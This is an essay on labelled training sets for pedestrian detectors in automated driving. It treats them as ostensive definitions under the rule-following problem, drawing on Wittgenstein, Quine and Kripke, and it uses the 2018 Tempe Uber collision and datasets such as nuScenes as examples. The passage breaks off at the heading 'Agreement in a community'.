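# Labelled training sets as ostensive definitions and the rule-following problem

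## How a labelled dataset comes to define "pedestrian"

An automated driving system sorts the things around it into classes, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and predicts the movement of each class differently. A detector, which is a model trained to find objects in sensor data, assigns each object its class. Engineers usually train the detector on recordings in which people have marked the pedestrians, rather than writing a rule for what a pedestrian is. The labelled dataset therefore serves in place of a definition. Philosophers have long argued over the rule-following problem, which is whether any finite set of examples can settle how a word applies to the next case. This problem arises in practice because a detector trained on a fixed number of images has to classify objects that nobody labelled.

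### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car fitted with an experimental driving system by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to affect the outcome. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The report gives the following timeline.

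| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's way |
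| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated a woman crossing the road as a new object each time, and predicted that she would either stay put or travel along a lane. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then by design delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. By then the hardest braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, so it began only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

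The right class, held steadily, might have been enough to save her. The software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, and an earlier document from the investigation, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the more careful final report, the system could predict a midblock crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian. Uber later ran the crash data through newer software and told the NTSB that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. That result comes from the company's own simulation, and the newer software differed in several other ways.

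The Board named the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while she looked at her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators contributed, as did the victim's impaired crossing and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. It also criticised the braking design, though it states that it does not assign blame. None of its findings concerns how Uber labelled its training data, so the case is not evidence for any philosophical thesis about rules. It does show that the class a system assigns to an object can decide what a car does next.

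The Board takes for granted, as most people would, that a woman walking beside a bicycle is a pedestrian. But *DrivIng* (2026), a driving dataset with twelve classes, lists "pushing" along with "standing" and "riding" as things a cyclist may be doing. If a detector trained on those labels had output "cyclist" in Tempe, it would have been right by its developers' own classification.

### From recording to trained detector

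Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) describe how they made *nuScenes*, a widely used public perception dataset. They drove two cars with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) through parts of Boston and Singapore. From 15 hours of driving they picked 1,000 scenes by hand, each 20 seconds long, favouring dense traffic, rare objects and dangerous situations. They took two moments per second from each scene, about 40,000 in all. In each moment, expert annotators drew a three-dimensional box around every object with at least one lidar or radar point on it, and gave the object one of 23 class names.

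For the detection task, Caesar and colleagues reduced those 23 names to ten classes by merging similar classes and dropping those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. "Adult", "child", "construction worker" and "police officer" all became "pedestrian". "Wheelchair" and "stroller" became "void", which means they belong to none of the ten classes. The stated rule for dropping a class is a count rather than a judgement about who is a pedestrian, yet it affects what a detector can learn about the word.

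Newer datasets follow the same steps with more automation. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) trimmed and thinned 1,218,990 recorded camera frames to about 156,000, which people and software then labelled. In *TruckDrive* (2026), a highway dataset, annotators chose more than 2,000 scenes and drew boxes, which software then refined. For *CLIFE* (2026), a roadside system for detecting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, an existing detector labelled the camera frames first. People then corrected its output, giving priority to rare classes such as scooterists and wheelchair users. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but where they looked less closely, the older detector's criteria for a pedestrian could pass into the new labels.

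The next step is to train a detector, which has a very large number of adjustable parameters. The training procedure repeatedly runs the detector on labelled examples, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It includes no explanation of why an annotator drew a particular box.

Developers hold back some labelled data to check whether the detector works on examples it wasn't trained on. The publishers of KITTI, an older dataset recorded in Karlsruhe, don't release their test labels, so *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) randomly splits the 7,481 publicly labelled images into 5,984 for training, which contain 3,591 pedestrians, and 1,497 for checking, which contain 896. A good score on the second group is evidence that the detector will agree with the annotators on more material of the same kind.

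What that evidence covers depends on what the held-back portion contains. Caesar and colleagues gave their training and test portions the same mix of countries, rain and darkness. Night scenes make up 11.6 per cent of the dataset. On the night scenes in the validation set, the detection scores of three systems were 36 to 58 per cent lower than on the whole validation set. An overall average would have hidden most of that drop. A kind of road user that appears in neither portion does not affect the score, so a detector could get every such case wrong and still pass.

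Conventional safety engineering works in the opposite order. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and test each stage against the description that came before it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that this presupposes a complete specification of what each component should do. The specification is needed because an engineer should be able to trace any behaviour of the finished software to a requirement, and to the hazard that requirement addresses. Using a training set in place of a specification breaks this traceability, since the set covers only some of the inputs the component will meet. For an input outside the set, there may be no written requirement to check the output against. *CADE* (Barzamini and Rahimi, 2022) describes the same change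 as a shift from requirements written in text to requirements implicit in images.

### Lists and conditions

Logicians distinguish the extension of a class name from its intension. The extension is everything the name applies to, including cases nobody has met. The intension is the condition something must satisfy to belong to the class. Two names can have the same extension but different intensions. In the textbook example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" state different conditions but, as far as anyone knows, apply to the same animals.

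A specification can therefore be intensional or extensional. An intensional specification states the condition for membership, for example that a pedestrian is a person travelling on foot. An extensional one lists members and non-members without stating the condition. A list is adequate for a small closed class, such as the cars in a company's test fleet, which can be defined by their registration numbers. A full list for "pedestrian" is impossible, so a labelled dataset is an extensional specification with nearly all of its entries missing. One colour image at the resolution of the nuScenes cameras, 1600 by 900 pixels, has 4,320,000 colour values. If each can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than ten million digits. Most of those images are noise, but the ones that could come from a street still vastly outnumber the images in any archive.

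A labelled dataset also resembles an ostensive definition, in which someone explains a word by pointing at examples of what it names. Here the box does the pointing and the class name is the word. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a learner could always interpret such pointing in more than one way. Unlike a pointing finger, a dataset also provides non-examples of pedestrians, namely the boxes around cars and the background outside every box. But a missing box doesn't reliably show that something is not a pedestrian. In nuScenes, a person may have no box only because no lidar or radar point reached them. KITTI has regions marked "don't care" that may contain unlabelled objects.

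Comparing the labels to a list and comparing them to pointing suggest different views of what the labels are for. On the first view, the labels constitute the class, and nothing beyond them determines who belongs. On the second, they convey a class that the developers already have in mind, and they can do that well or badly. Anyone who calls a label a mistake is leaning towards the second view, because a list that constitutes the class cannot be wrong about it.

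### Notation

Let $X$ be the set of all possible inputs. To keep things simple, take an input to be one marked region of a sensor recording, and ask of it only whether it shows a pedestrian. (A real detector also has to find the region, choose among several classes and report a confidence.) The labelled dataset is a finite list of pairs

$$(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots, (x_n, y_n),$$

where each $x_i$ is an input and each $y_i$ is "yes" or "no". A class is a function $c$ from $X$ to {yes, no}, which gives an answer for every input, labelled or not. The class fits the data if $c(x_i) = y_i$ for every $i$ from 1 to $n$.

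The developers want the detector to recognise an intended class, $c$. We assume for now that the annotators made no mistakes, so $c$ fits the training data. A rival class is a function $c'$ that also fits, but $c'(x) \neq c(x)$ for some unlabelled $x$. The trained detector is a third function, $d$, also from $X$ to {yes, no}. It may match $c$, a rival, or no class that anyone has a name for, and it need not fit all of its training data.

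The notation hides one difficulty. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, mention a pedestrian's reflection as a case that annotators need instructions for. A reflection in a shop window could in principle produce the same pixels as a person, and then no function of the pixels could label both correctly. We assume that the inputs carry enough information to tell such scenes apart.

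### Three questions about one wheelchair user

Suppose a training set contains adults, children, police officers and construction workers, all on foot, and no wheelchair users, because none passed the cameras. A car trained on this set then encounters a woman crossing the road in a wheelchair. Call this input $x^*$. "Is she a pedestrian?" could mean three questions.

The prediction question is what the detector will output, the value of $d(x^*)$. It poses no philosophical puzzle, because anyone with the detector and the recording can run the detector and see. The answer is specific to that detector, though. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different result even when the training set stays the same, so one detector might output "yes" and another trained on the same set might output "no".

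The evidence question is which class the labels give us reason to believe in. The annotators marked people of different ages and occupations, which favours "person", but everyone they marked was upright, as we would expect if the class were "upright person". If a dozen wheelchair users had gone by and the annotators had left them all unmarked, that would be strong evidence for the narrower class. But none went by, so the labels don't show whether the class includes wheelchair users, and any preference for "person" over "upright person" has to rest on something other than the labels.

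The standard question is then what makes "yes" a correct or an incorrect answer for $x^*$. Running the detector cannot settle this, because the twins disagree and each is doing exactly what its training made it do. More evidence about the labels does not settle it either, because asking whether they support "person" over "upright person" assumes that one of these was the intended class. The developers may have meant to include wheelchair users, but if they never thought of wheelchairs while building the dataset, it is fair to ask what fact about them made their intention cover wheelchair users.

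People in the field switch between these questions easily, and often harmlessly. A test engineer who says the detector "thinks wheelchair users aren't pedestrians" is answering the prediction question. A reviewer who calls that output an error is assuming some answer to the standard question.

### Underdetermination and vagueness

The wheelchair case is an example of underdetermination, in which several sharp classes fit the same labels. "Person" and "upright person" can each be defined as precisely as anyone likes, and both fit the labels, but they give different definite answers for $x^*$.

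Vagueness is a separate problem. A class is vague if it has borderline cases, whose membership stays unclear even when everyone agrees which class is meant and knows all the facts. For example, a man getting off his bicycle is a cyclist while he is riding and a pedestrian once he has walked away from it. In between, when he has one foot on a pedal and the other on the road, a person who understands both words may be unable to say which he is. A function from $X$ to {yes, no} must answer yes or no for every case, so it can't represent a borderline one. To represent a vague class, one would have to leave the function undefined for borderline cases or add a third value.

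Extra labels can rule out a rival reading of "pedestrian" or settle a borderline case. Labelling one wheelchair user "yes" eliminates "upright person", though plenty of other rivals survive. Labelling the man with one foot on the pedal draws a boundary where none existed, making the class slightly sharper than the one people had before. That may be well worth doing, since a car has to respond to him either way.

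A bad view of the object is a different problem from either of these. The *CLIFE* team kept its heavy-rain and night recordings out of the measured evaluation because reliable labels were hard to establish for them. When a dark shape at the kerb could be a person or a post, the class can be clear even though the facts about the object are not. A better camera would help identify the shape, but it would not settle whether the man with one foot on the pedal or the woman in the wheelchair belongs to the class.

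## Wittgenstein's pointing example and the single labelled box

The smallest possible labelled dataset is one image with one box and one class name. In §§28–36 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) examines what happens when someone explains a word by pointing at an example, and argues that pointing cannot by itself settle what the word applies to. If it could, any one box would define its class, and the gaps in larger datasets would not matter.

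### Two nuts

In §28 a speaker points at two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". Wittgenstein calls this definition perfectly exact. Yet a hearer who doesn't know what the speaker wants to name may think "two" is the name of this group of nuts. Conversely, if the speaker wants to name the group, the hearer may take the name for a number. A hearer could even take a person's name for the name of a colour or a point of the compass. Wittgenstein concludes that "an ostensive definition can be variously interpreted in every case". He claims only that misunderstanding is always possible, and he allows that the hearer may well understand.

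The speaker can try to prevent a misunderstanding by adding a word for the kind of thing being named, as in "This number is called 'two'." In §29 Wittgenstein accepts that this sometimes works. But the hearer then has to understand "number", and anyone who explains that with further words relies on the hearer understanding those. Later in the book he generalizes this problem, using the example of a pupil who has to keep adding two. He doesn't think the speaker needs an endless chain of definitions, and compares that idea to saying a road has no last house because someone could always build another. Whether the speaker needs the word "number" depends on whether this hearer would misunderstand without it. The hearer's later use of "two" shows how he understood it, since someone who thinks the word names the nuts the speaker pointed to won't apply it to a pair of chairs.

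An objector in §33 replies that the hearer only needs to know whether the speaker is pointing to the shape, the colour or the number. Wittgenstein asks the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number. The finger moves in much the same way each time, so people say their attention shifted. He asks what this shift consists in and finds no single thing. To attend to a colour, people may cover the outline with a hand, or stare and try to remember where they saw that colour before. To attend to a shape, they may trace it, or screw up their eyes until the colour blurs.

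In §34, Wittgenstein imagines a speaker who does and feels the same thing every time he attends to a shape. A hearer can see the speaker's eyes follow the outline of a circular object, and even share his feelings, but still go on to use "circle" for the wrong things. According to §35, whether the speaker pointed to the shape depends on what happened before and after the pointing. Wittgenstein compares this to chess, where pushing a piece of wood across a board counts as a move only as part of a game.

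One could raise the same objection about labelling, since the annotator presumably knew what she was attending to when she drew the box. If a labelling tool recorded her eye movements and her dictated thoughts, a learner would have more evidence and would probably avoid some misreadings. But someone would still have to work out how the recording bears on the next image. Even if we knew that her eyes had followed the outline of a woman's body, we wouldn't know from that how to label a man in a wheelchair.

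### One box and six readings

A photograph might show a woman walking along a pavement towards the camera, pushing a bicycle that overlaps her body and hides one shin. An annotator draws a slightly loose box around both the woman and the bicycle and labels it "pedestrian". At least six readings of the label fit this example.

| What "pedestrian" could apply to | A further label that would rule this out |
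|---|---|
| this particular woman | "pedestrian" on anybody else |
| any person | "cyclist", and not "pedestrian", on someone riding a bicycle |
| a person together with a bicycle | "pedestrian" on someone without a bicycle |
| an upright human silhouette | "pedestrian" on a man crouching to tie his shoelace |
| someone on a pavement | "pedestrian" on someone crossing the road |
| the visible part of a person | a "pedestrian" box that continues behind a parked car, down to where a half-hidden man's feet must be |

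The reading "any person", probably the first to come to mind, is too broad because it includes a driver behind a windscreen.

Each label in the right-hand column rules out a misreading only if the annotators use "pedestrian" for one class throughout. A learner who sees the word on someone without a bicycle could instead conclude that it has two meanings, as "bank" does. The further labels are also acts of pointing, so they can be misread too. The crouching man rules out "upright silhouette", but he fits "silhouette of a person with both feet on the ground", which would leave out many wheelchair users.

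The reading in the bottom row is unusual because only the position of the box's edges separates "the visible part of a person" from "a person". Any image that shows one also shows the other, so a "yes" or "no" label could never separate them.

### Quine's "gavagai"

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine built an argument on alternatives of this kind. He imagines a linguist working on a language that nobody has translated. A speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and disagrees when none is. The word might mean "rabbit", the obvious translation, but it might also apply to brief temporal stages of rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. It might even name the single scattered object that all rabbits together make up, or the property of rabbithood. More pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of one and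 to a part of one.

The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the one that was here earlier. A "yes" seems to favour whole, lasting rabbits. But the linguist must already have translated "the same" to ask this, and Quine points out that the native expression might mean "stages of the same animal". In that case the "yes" fits rabbit stages equally well. He thinks there is an objective fact about when speakers agree to the whole sentence "Gavagai", but none about which of these things the word refers to.

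The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine thinks there is no fact about reference to discover, because he holds that only speakers' dispositions to observable behaviour could fix one, and these fit all the translations. Many philosophers reject this. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, singles out Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor as sources of proposed counterexamples. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both develop versions of the "same gavagai" test, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard reply that a translator can always adjust the rest of the translation to fit. Other critics object that Quine's conclusion would also apply to one's own language, so an English speaker could not know what she means by "rabbit".

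Wittgenstein draws no such conclusion about "two". A hearer who misunderstands the word will say something wrong about the chairs, and a teacher can then correct him. Quine still saw a kinship between their views. He remarks in a footnote that his doctrine may seem less paradoxical to readers of the later Wittgenstein than to others.

For a car, the ordinary misreadings are the more dangerous ones. "Pedestrian" and "temporal stage of a pedestrian" apply to the same inputs in $X$, so they correspond to one function $c$ and neither is a rival class in the sense defined earlier. The car would brake for the same things whichever of them the word referred to. "Someone on a pavement" corresponds to a different function, and a detector that has learned it will fail to detect somebody who steps into the road.

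### Why pointing normally works

People do learn words from examples, usually without trouble. Wittgenstein's explanation in §30 is that an ostensive definition works when the hearer already knows what role the word plays. If I know that someone is explaining a colour word, "That is called 'sepia'" helps me understand it. The example in §31 is the king in chess. "This is the king" tells a learner how to use the piece only if the place for it "was already prepared", that is, if he knows the rules and lacks only the shape of the king. He need not be able to state the rules, since he may have learned board games by watching. But he must be able to do something with a piece in a game before he can sensibly ask what this one is called.

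This raises the problem of how anyone learns a first word. Wittgenstein quotes Augustine's account of his own childhood, in which the infant watches adults name things and works out what they mean. He objects in §32 that Augustine describes the child as if it were a visitor to a foreign country who already had a language, only not this one. In §§5–6 he describes early teaching as training. In his example, a builder calls "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. Adults train children to act on these calls, partly by pointing at a slab while saying the word. Wittgenstein calls this ostensive teaching rather than ostensive definition, because the child cannot yet ask what anything is called. He adds that the same pointing combined with different training would produce a quite different understanding, just as a lever is a brake lever only when it is connected to the rest of the brake.

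Engineers also say that they "train" a detector. Valeri (2025), in *Bring Me an Apple!*, notes that Wittgenstein's German term for training, *Abrichtung*, ordinarily refers to training animals, and that he elsewhere lists example, reward and punishment among its methods. Adjusting a detector until its outputs match the labels is fairly similar, so the shared word is more than a coincidence of English. But Valeri argues that training alone does not explain how people learn a practice. On her reading, they also need a feeling, refined by experience, for when to keep a rule and when to modify or abandon it.

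### What a detector has in place of preparation

A detector always receives its labelled box as part of a larger training setup. The developers have already fixed a list of classes and a format for boxes, and they supply negative examples and a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Together these might play the same role for the detector as knowledge of the game does for the chess learner.

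The class list helps fix what a label means, much as the word "number" does in "This number is called 'two'". If the list has, say, ten classes, "pedestrian" contrasts with "car" and "bicycle", and it cannot be one woman's name if the label also appears on other people. But a conventional detector receives the classes only as numbered outputs. If the engineers swapped the numbers for "pedestrian" and "traffic cone" throughout the dataset, training would go on as before. The list therefore gives the detector no information that "pedestrian" is a word for a kind of road user.

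The box format requires every answer to have a location and edges. This excludes readings on which the label describes the whole scene, such as "daytime". It also excludes applying "pedestrian" to each undetached part of a person, which Quine's linguist could not rule out by pointing. A detector that did this would draw separate boxes around a head and a hand, and these would not match the labelled boxes. Quine could reinterpret the labels as marking each complete set of parts, but the boxes would be the same. The format leaves open which features of the thing inside the box the label depends on.

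Negative examples exclude far more. In a slip printed beside §30, Wittgenstein asks whether one could define "red" by pointing at something that is not red, and compares this to explaining "modest" by pointing at an arrogant man. He says the method's ambiguity is no argument against it, since any definition can be misunderstood, but he questions whether it still counts as a definition. An unmarked lamp post shows that being tall and upright on a pavement isn't enough for the label, but not whether the post lacks it because it isn't human, cannot move or is too thin.

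The loss function corresponds to reward and correction. Quine describes a baby who happens to babble "Mama" as its mother's face appears, and whose mother rewards it. If a breeze was blowing at that moment, the reward also strengthens the baby's tendency to say "Mama" when it feels a breeze. That tendency dies out because later breezes bring no reward. For a detector, a pavement can play the part of the breeze. But if everyone labelled "pedestrian" is on a pavement, the detector can depend on the pavement as well as the person without increasing its loss, so the loss does not correct this dependence. For an image without labels, the loss cannot be computed.

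All of this does prepare the detector in a limited sense, since it fixes what form an answer takes and what counts as matching a label. It needn't settle every case, since human preparation doesn't either. I can know that "sepia" is a colour word without knowing where sepia ends and brown begins. But I can ask about a doubtful shade, and other speakers can correct me for as long as I use the word. Usually nobody can correct a detector in a car on the road before it must act. The detector also lacks most of the word's role, like someone who can pick out the chess king by its shape but has never seen a game. In the Tempe car, the class determined which movements the software predicted, but a detector trained only to match boxes and names learns nothing about how the rest of the car uses its output.

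To test whether the training setup fixes the class, we can hold the setup constant and vary the class that the developers intend. Suppose two teams use the same recordings, in which nobody is pushing a bicycle. One team intends "pedestrian" to include people who push bicycles, while the other follows the *DrivIng* scheme and counts them as cyclists. Both teams draw the same boxes and use the same class list, negative examples, loss function and initial random settings, so they get the same detector. When later shown a woman pushing a bicycle, it outputs "cyclist", which is an error for the first team and correct for the second. The teams may have written their intentions down in instructions to annotators, but those instructions were not part of the detector's training data. Whatever makes its answer wrong for one team and right for the other must therefore lie outside the training setup,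 perhaps in what each team meant by "pedestrian" when it drew the boxes.

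## Kripke's "quus" and the detector's past answers

If the same output can be wrong for one team and right for the other, some fact about each team must have determined what it meant by "pedestrian". In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke discusses how hard it is to find such a fact. He imagines a sceptic who asks what made a person mean one thing by a word rather than another, and who finds fault with every reply. Kripke took the problem from §§185–242 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein discusses what it is to follow a rule.

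### The pupil who writes 1004

In §185 a pupil has learned to write out number series on orders such as "+1" and "+2", and his teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000. Told to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way as before. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand "+2" as we would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and so on. He compares the pupil to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. Going over the old examples won't help, because the pupil got them all right and thinks 1004 fits them.

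The teacher will want to say that he already meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein accepts this in §187, provided it doesn't imply that the teacher thought of that step when he gave the order. The teacher's remark means roughly that he would have said 1002 if someone had asked him. Wittgenstein likens it to saying that you would have jumped in if a certain man had fallen into the water. Developers who never thought about wheelchairs can say that they meant to include wheelchair users in the same sense. That is a claim about how they would have answered, and it can be true, false or unclear.

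In §201 Wittgenstein states a paradox. A rule seems unable to determine what anyone should do, because any action accords with the rule on some interpretation of it. Writing 1004 accords with "+2" as the pupil interprets it. But if every action can accord with a rule, every action can also conflict with it, so it makes no sense to speak of accord or conflict. Wittgenstein immediately adds that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, and Kripke's critics give this remark great weight.

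### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, and Kripke picks a low one for convenience.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic then suggests that by "plus" and "+" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

$$
x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
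$$

If so, she should have answered 5 to keep using the word as she had before. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 and disputes only that Jones meant addition by "plus".

Kripke calls this suggestion crazy, but he says that if it is false, something about Jones must make it false. A satisfactory reply has to identify the fact that made her mean plus rather than quus and show why that fact justifies the answer 125. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows Jones a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her own mind and behaviour. If she still can't find the fact, he concludes that it doesn't exist. He is therefore asking the standard question rather than the evidence question. The problem also applies to the present, because if nothing ever made Jones mean plus rather than quus, nothing does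 so today.

Kripke endorses neither this argument nor the response he then gives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out. He presents it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Many readers think he misread Wittgenstein. Wright (1984) agrees with them, but still spends most of a paper discussing the argument on its own merits.

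### The facts Kripke rejects

Jones's past answers can't refute the sceptic. Every sum she has done involved numbers below 57, where plus and quus agree. If she does some larger sums, he can raise the threshold above those numbers.

Jones might reply that she never relied on examples, because she learned an instruction. To add two numbers, she was told to count out a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count the result. For 68 + 57, this gives 125 only if "count" meant count. Kripke's sceptic suggests that it meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Jones could explain "count" in other words, but the sceptic would then reinterpret those. Having the instruction in her head rather than on paper makes no difference. Boghossian (1989)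 explains in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that a thought about how to use "+" helps only if it already has a definite content, and explaining what gives it that content is the same problem again.

The most discussed reply is that Jones meant plus because she was disposed to give sums. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. One of Kripke's three objections is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers.

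Another objection is that dispositions include errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means by "+", she means a function that yields 28 here, and her answer counts as correct. Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition concerns what Jones will say, whereas the meaning of "+" concerns what she should say.

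Pointing to a machine that adds doesn't help either. A real machine has finitely many parts, which wear out and jam, and whether a particular movement counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer intended. If we point to the machine's program instead, that is a written instruction, which someone still has to interpret.

Kripke rejects the suggestion that we should prefer plus because it is simpler than quus. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, he argues, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for them to describe. Kripke and Wright also observe that Jones doesn't work out what she means by looking for the best explanation of her past sums. David Lewis turned the appeal to simplicity into a claim about the world, that adding is a more natural thing to intend than quadding.

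Kripke also rejects the idea that meaning plus is a distinctive experience. Even if Jones had a particular kind of headache whenever she thought of "+", the headache wouldn't determine that she should say 125. Calling meaning plus a primitive state unlike any other doesn't explain how a finite state of mind could determine the answers to all the sums she hasn't done. The German logician Gottlob Frege held that the sense of "+" is an abstract object that exists whether or not anyone thinks of it. Kripke can grant that such an object would settle every sum, but he asks what in Jones's mind makes her grasp this object rather than the one for quus.

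The sceptic concludes that no fact made Jones mean plus, and that "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". Kripke finds this conclusion intolerable, but he doesn't think any of these replies defeats it.

### A rival class for "pedestrian"

We can build a rival class for "pedestrian" in the same way. Suppose that everyone in a labelled dataset is standing, walking or stooping a little, and that nobody's back is tilted as much as 57 degrees from the vertical. Let $t(x)$ be the tilt of the person's back in input $x$, and set it to 0 if no person is there. The developers intend a class $c$ that includes people in any posture. Now define "quedestrian" as follows:

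$$
q(x) = \begin{cases} c(x) & \text{if } t(x) < 57 \\ \text{no} & \text{if } t(x) \geq 57 \end{cases}
$$

The classes $c$ and $q$ match on every labelled example but differ on a man who has slipped on the ice and is lying across a crossing, since he is a pedestrian but not a quedestrian.

Suppose the trained detector outputs "no" for a man who is lying down, and the developers record a missed pedestrian. Kripke's sceptic tells them that the detector learned "quedestrian", which excludes people lying down, and applied it correctly. The detector's past outputs don't refute the sceptic, because nobody was lying down in the training images or the held-back ones. The name "pedestrian" in the class list is one more sign to interpret. The developers could add a sentence saying that posture doesn't matter, which would help a human reader, but a conventional detector can't use it.

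That leaves the weights, the adjustable numbers set by training, which give the detector its dispositions. A detector takes inputs of a fixed size, so $X$ is finite, though enormous, and the detector produces an output for every member of it. It has no equivalent of a sum too long for Jones to read, so Kripke's objection about finitude applies to Jones's brain but not to the weights. The weights, with the program that runs them, determine the whole function $d$, including its value for the fallen man.

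This fully answers the prediction question but does not answer the standard question. If the class is whatever the detector assigns to it, the detector cannot make mistakes. The systems that scored so much lower on the night scenes of nuScenes would then have got no worse at night, because they would have been perfectly applying a class that leaves out many people after dark, and no safety engineer could accept that description.

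To treat the weights as a standard, we would have to separate the outputs that show the detector working properly from those that show it failing. Wittgenstein raised this difficulty about the pianola, a piano that plays from a roll of punched paper. Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, traces the example through his writings. The holes in the roll can't simply mean whatever notes they cause, because a pianola in bad repair may hiss and bang. Nor does it help to say that they mean the notes they would cause in a pianola in good repair, because a pianola is in good repair only if it plays the notes that the holes mean. In §193 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein adds that people talk as if a machine already contained all its future movements, and forget that its parts can bend, break or melt.

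A detector can break too. A memory fault might change one of its weights so that it now outputs "yes" for the fallen man. An engineer can compare files and establish that the weights differ from those the company released, but the comparison can't show whether the fault damaged the detector or improved it. That depends on whether the developers wanted it to find pedestrians, who include the fallen man, or quedestrians, who don't.

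### Idealised dispositions

Defenders of the dispositional view reply that only some dispositions determine meaning. Boghossian thinks Kripke gives up too soon on the problem of finitude. Physicists state laws for ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed, so we might likewise say what Jones would answer with a better brain and a longer life. But only certain idealisations are legitimate. A tortoise can't outrun a hare just because a much bigger and faster tortoise would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian later took a harder line on idealisation. With a brain the size of the universe, Jones would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't make her a potential world champion.

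Errors are more troublesome. On a dark night, Boghossian might call a horsey-looking cow a horse. If his dispositions determined what "horse" means, the word would mean "horse or cow". The usual remedy is to count only what people would say in good conditions, where they don't make mistakes. The theory has to describe those conditions without mentioning what anyone means or believes, or it would be circular. Fred Dretske proposed the conditions in which the speaker learned the word, and others have proposed those in which the speaker's mind works as evolution shaped it to.

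Boghossian argues that no such description will succeed, because what people take a thing to be depends on what else they believe. Someone who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, may take it for a magpie because she thinks all the birds nearby are magpies, or because she trusts the Pope and he said it was one. A description of good conditions would have to exclude every set of beliefs that could mislead her. There are endlessly many such sets, and we can't exclude them without saying what the beliefs are about, which the theory was supposed to explain.

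This objection is strong against a theory about people but much weaker against one about a conventional detector, which has no background beliefs. An engineer could specify good conditions in physical terms: daylight, a clean lens, and an object 20 metres away with nothing in front of it. But then we have to decide whether the conditions include people lying down. If they do, the theory makes "no" the correct answer for the fallen man, because the detector outputs "no" even in perfect visibility. If they include only the kinds of scene that appeared in training, as Dretske's proposal suggests, the fallen man is excluded, and "pedestrian" and "quedestrian" fit equally well. We could choose conditions under which the detector classifies pedestrians correctly, but then we would be using the intended class to select the evidence for it.

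The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar complaint about a proposal that Jared Warren published in 2020. According to Warren, Jones means addition if she reliably gives the sum in normal situations, where she is sober, rested and clear-headed, and if other answers become vanishingly rare as she does more problems. But Jones would also meet these conditions if she meant quus and kept getting it wrong while clear-headed.

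The developers' dispositions seem more promising than the detector's. If developers see a photograph of the fallen man, they will say at once that he is a pedestrian. In practice, a reviewer would rely on that kind of answer, and I can't see anyone doubting it in this case. But developers also mistake posts for people in the dark, and their answers about the woman in the wheelchair might depend on how the question was worded. We would need to sort their good dispositions from their bad ones, and since developers do have background beliefs, Boghossian's objection applies in full.

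### Agreement in a community

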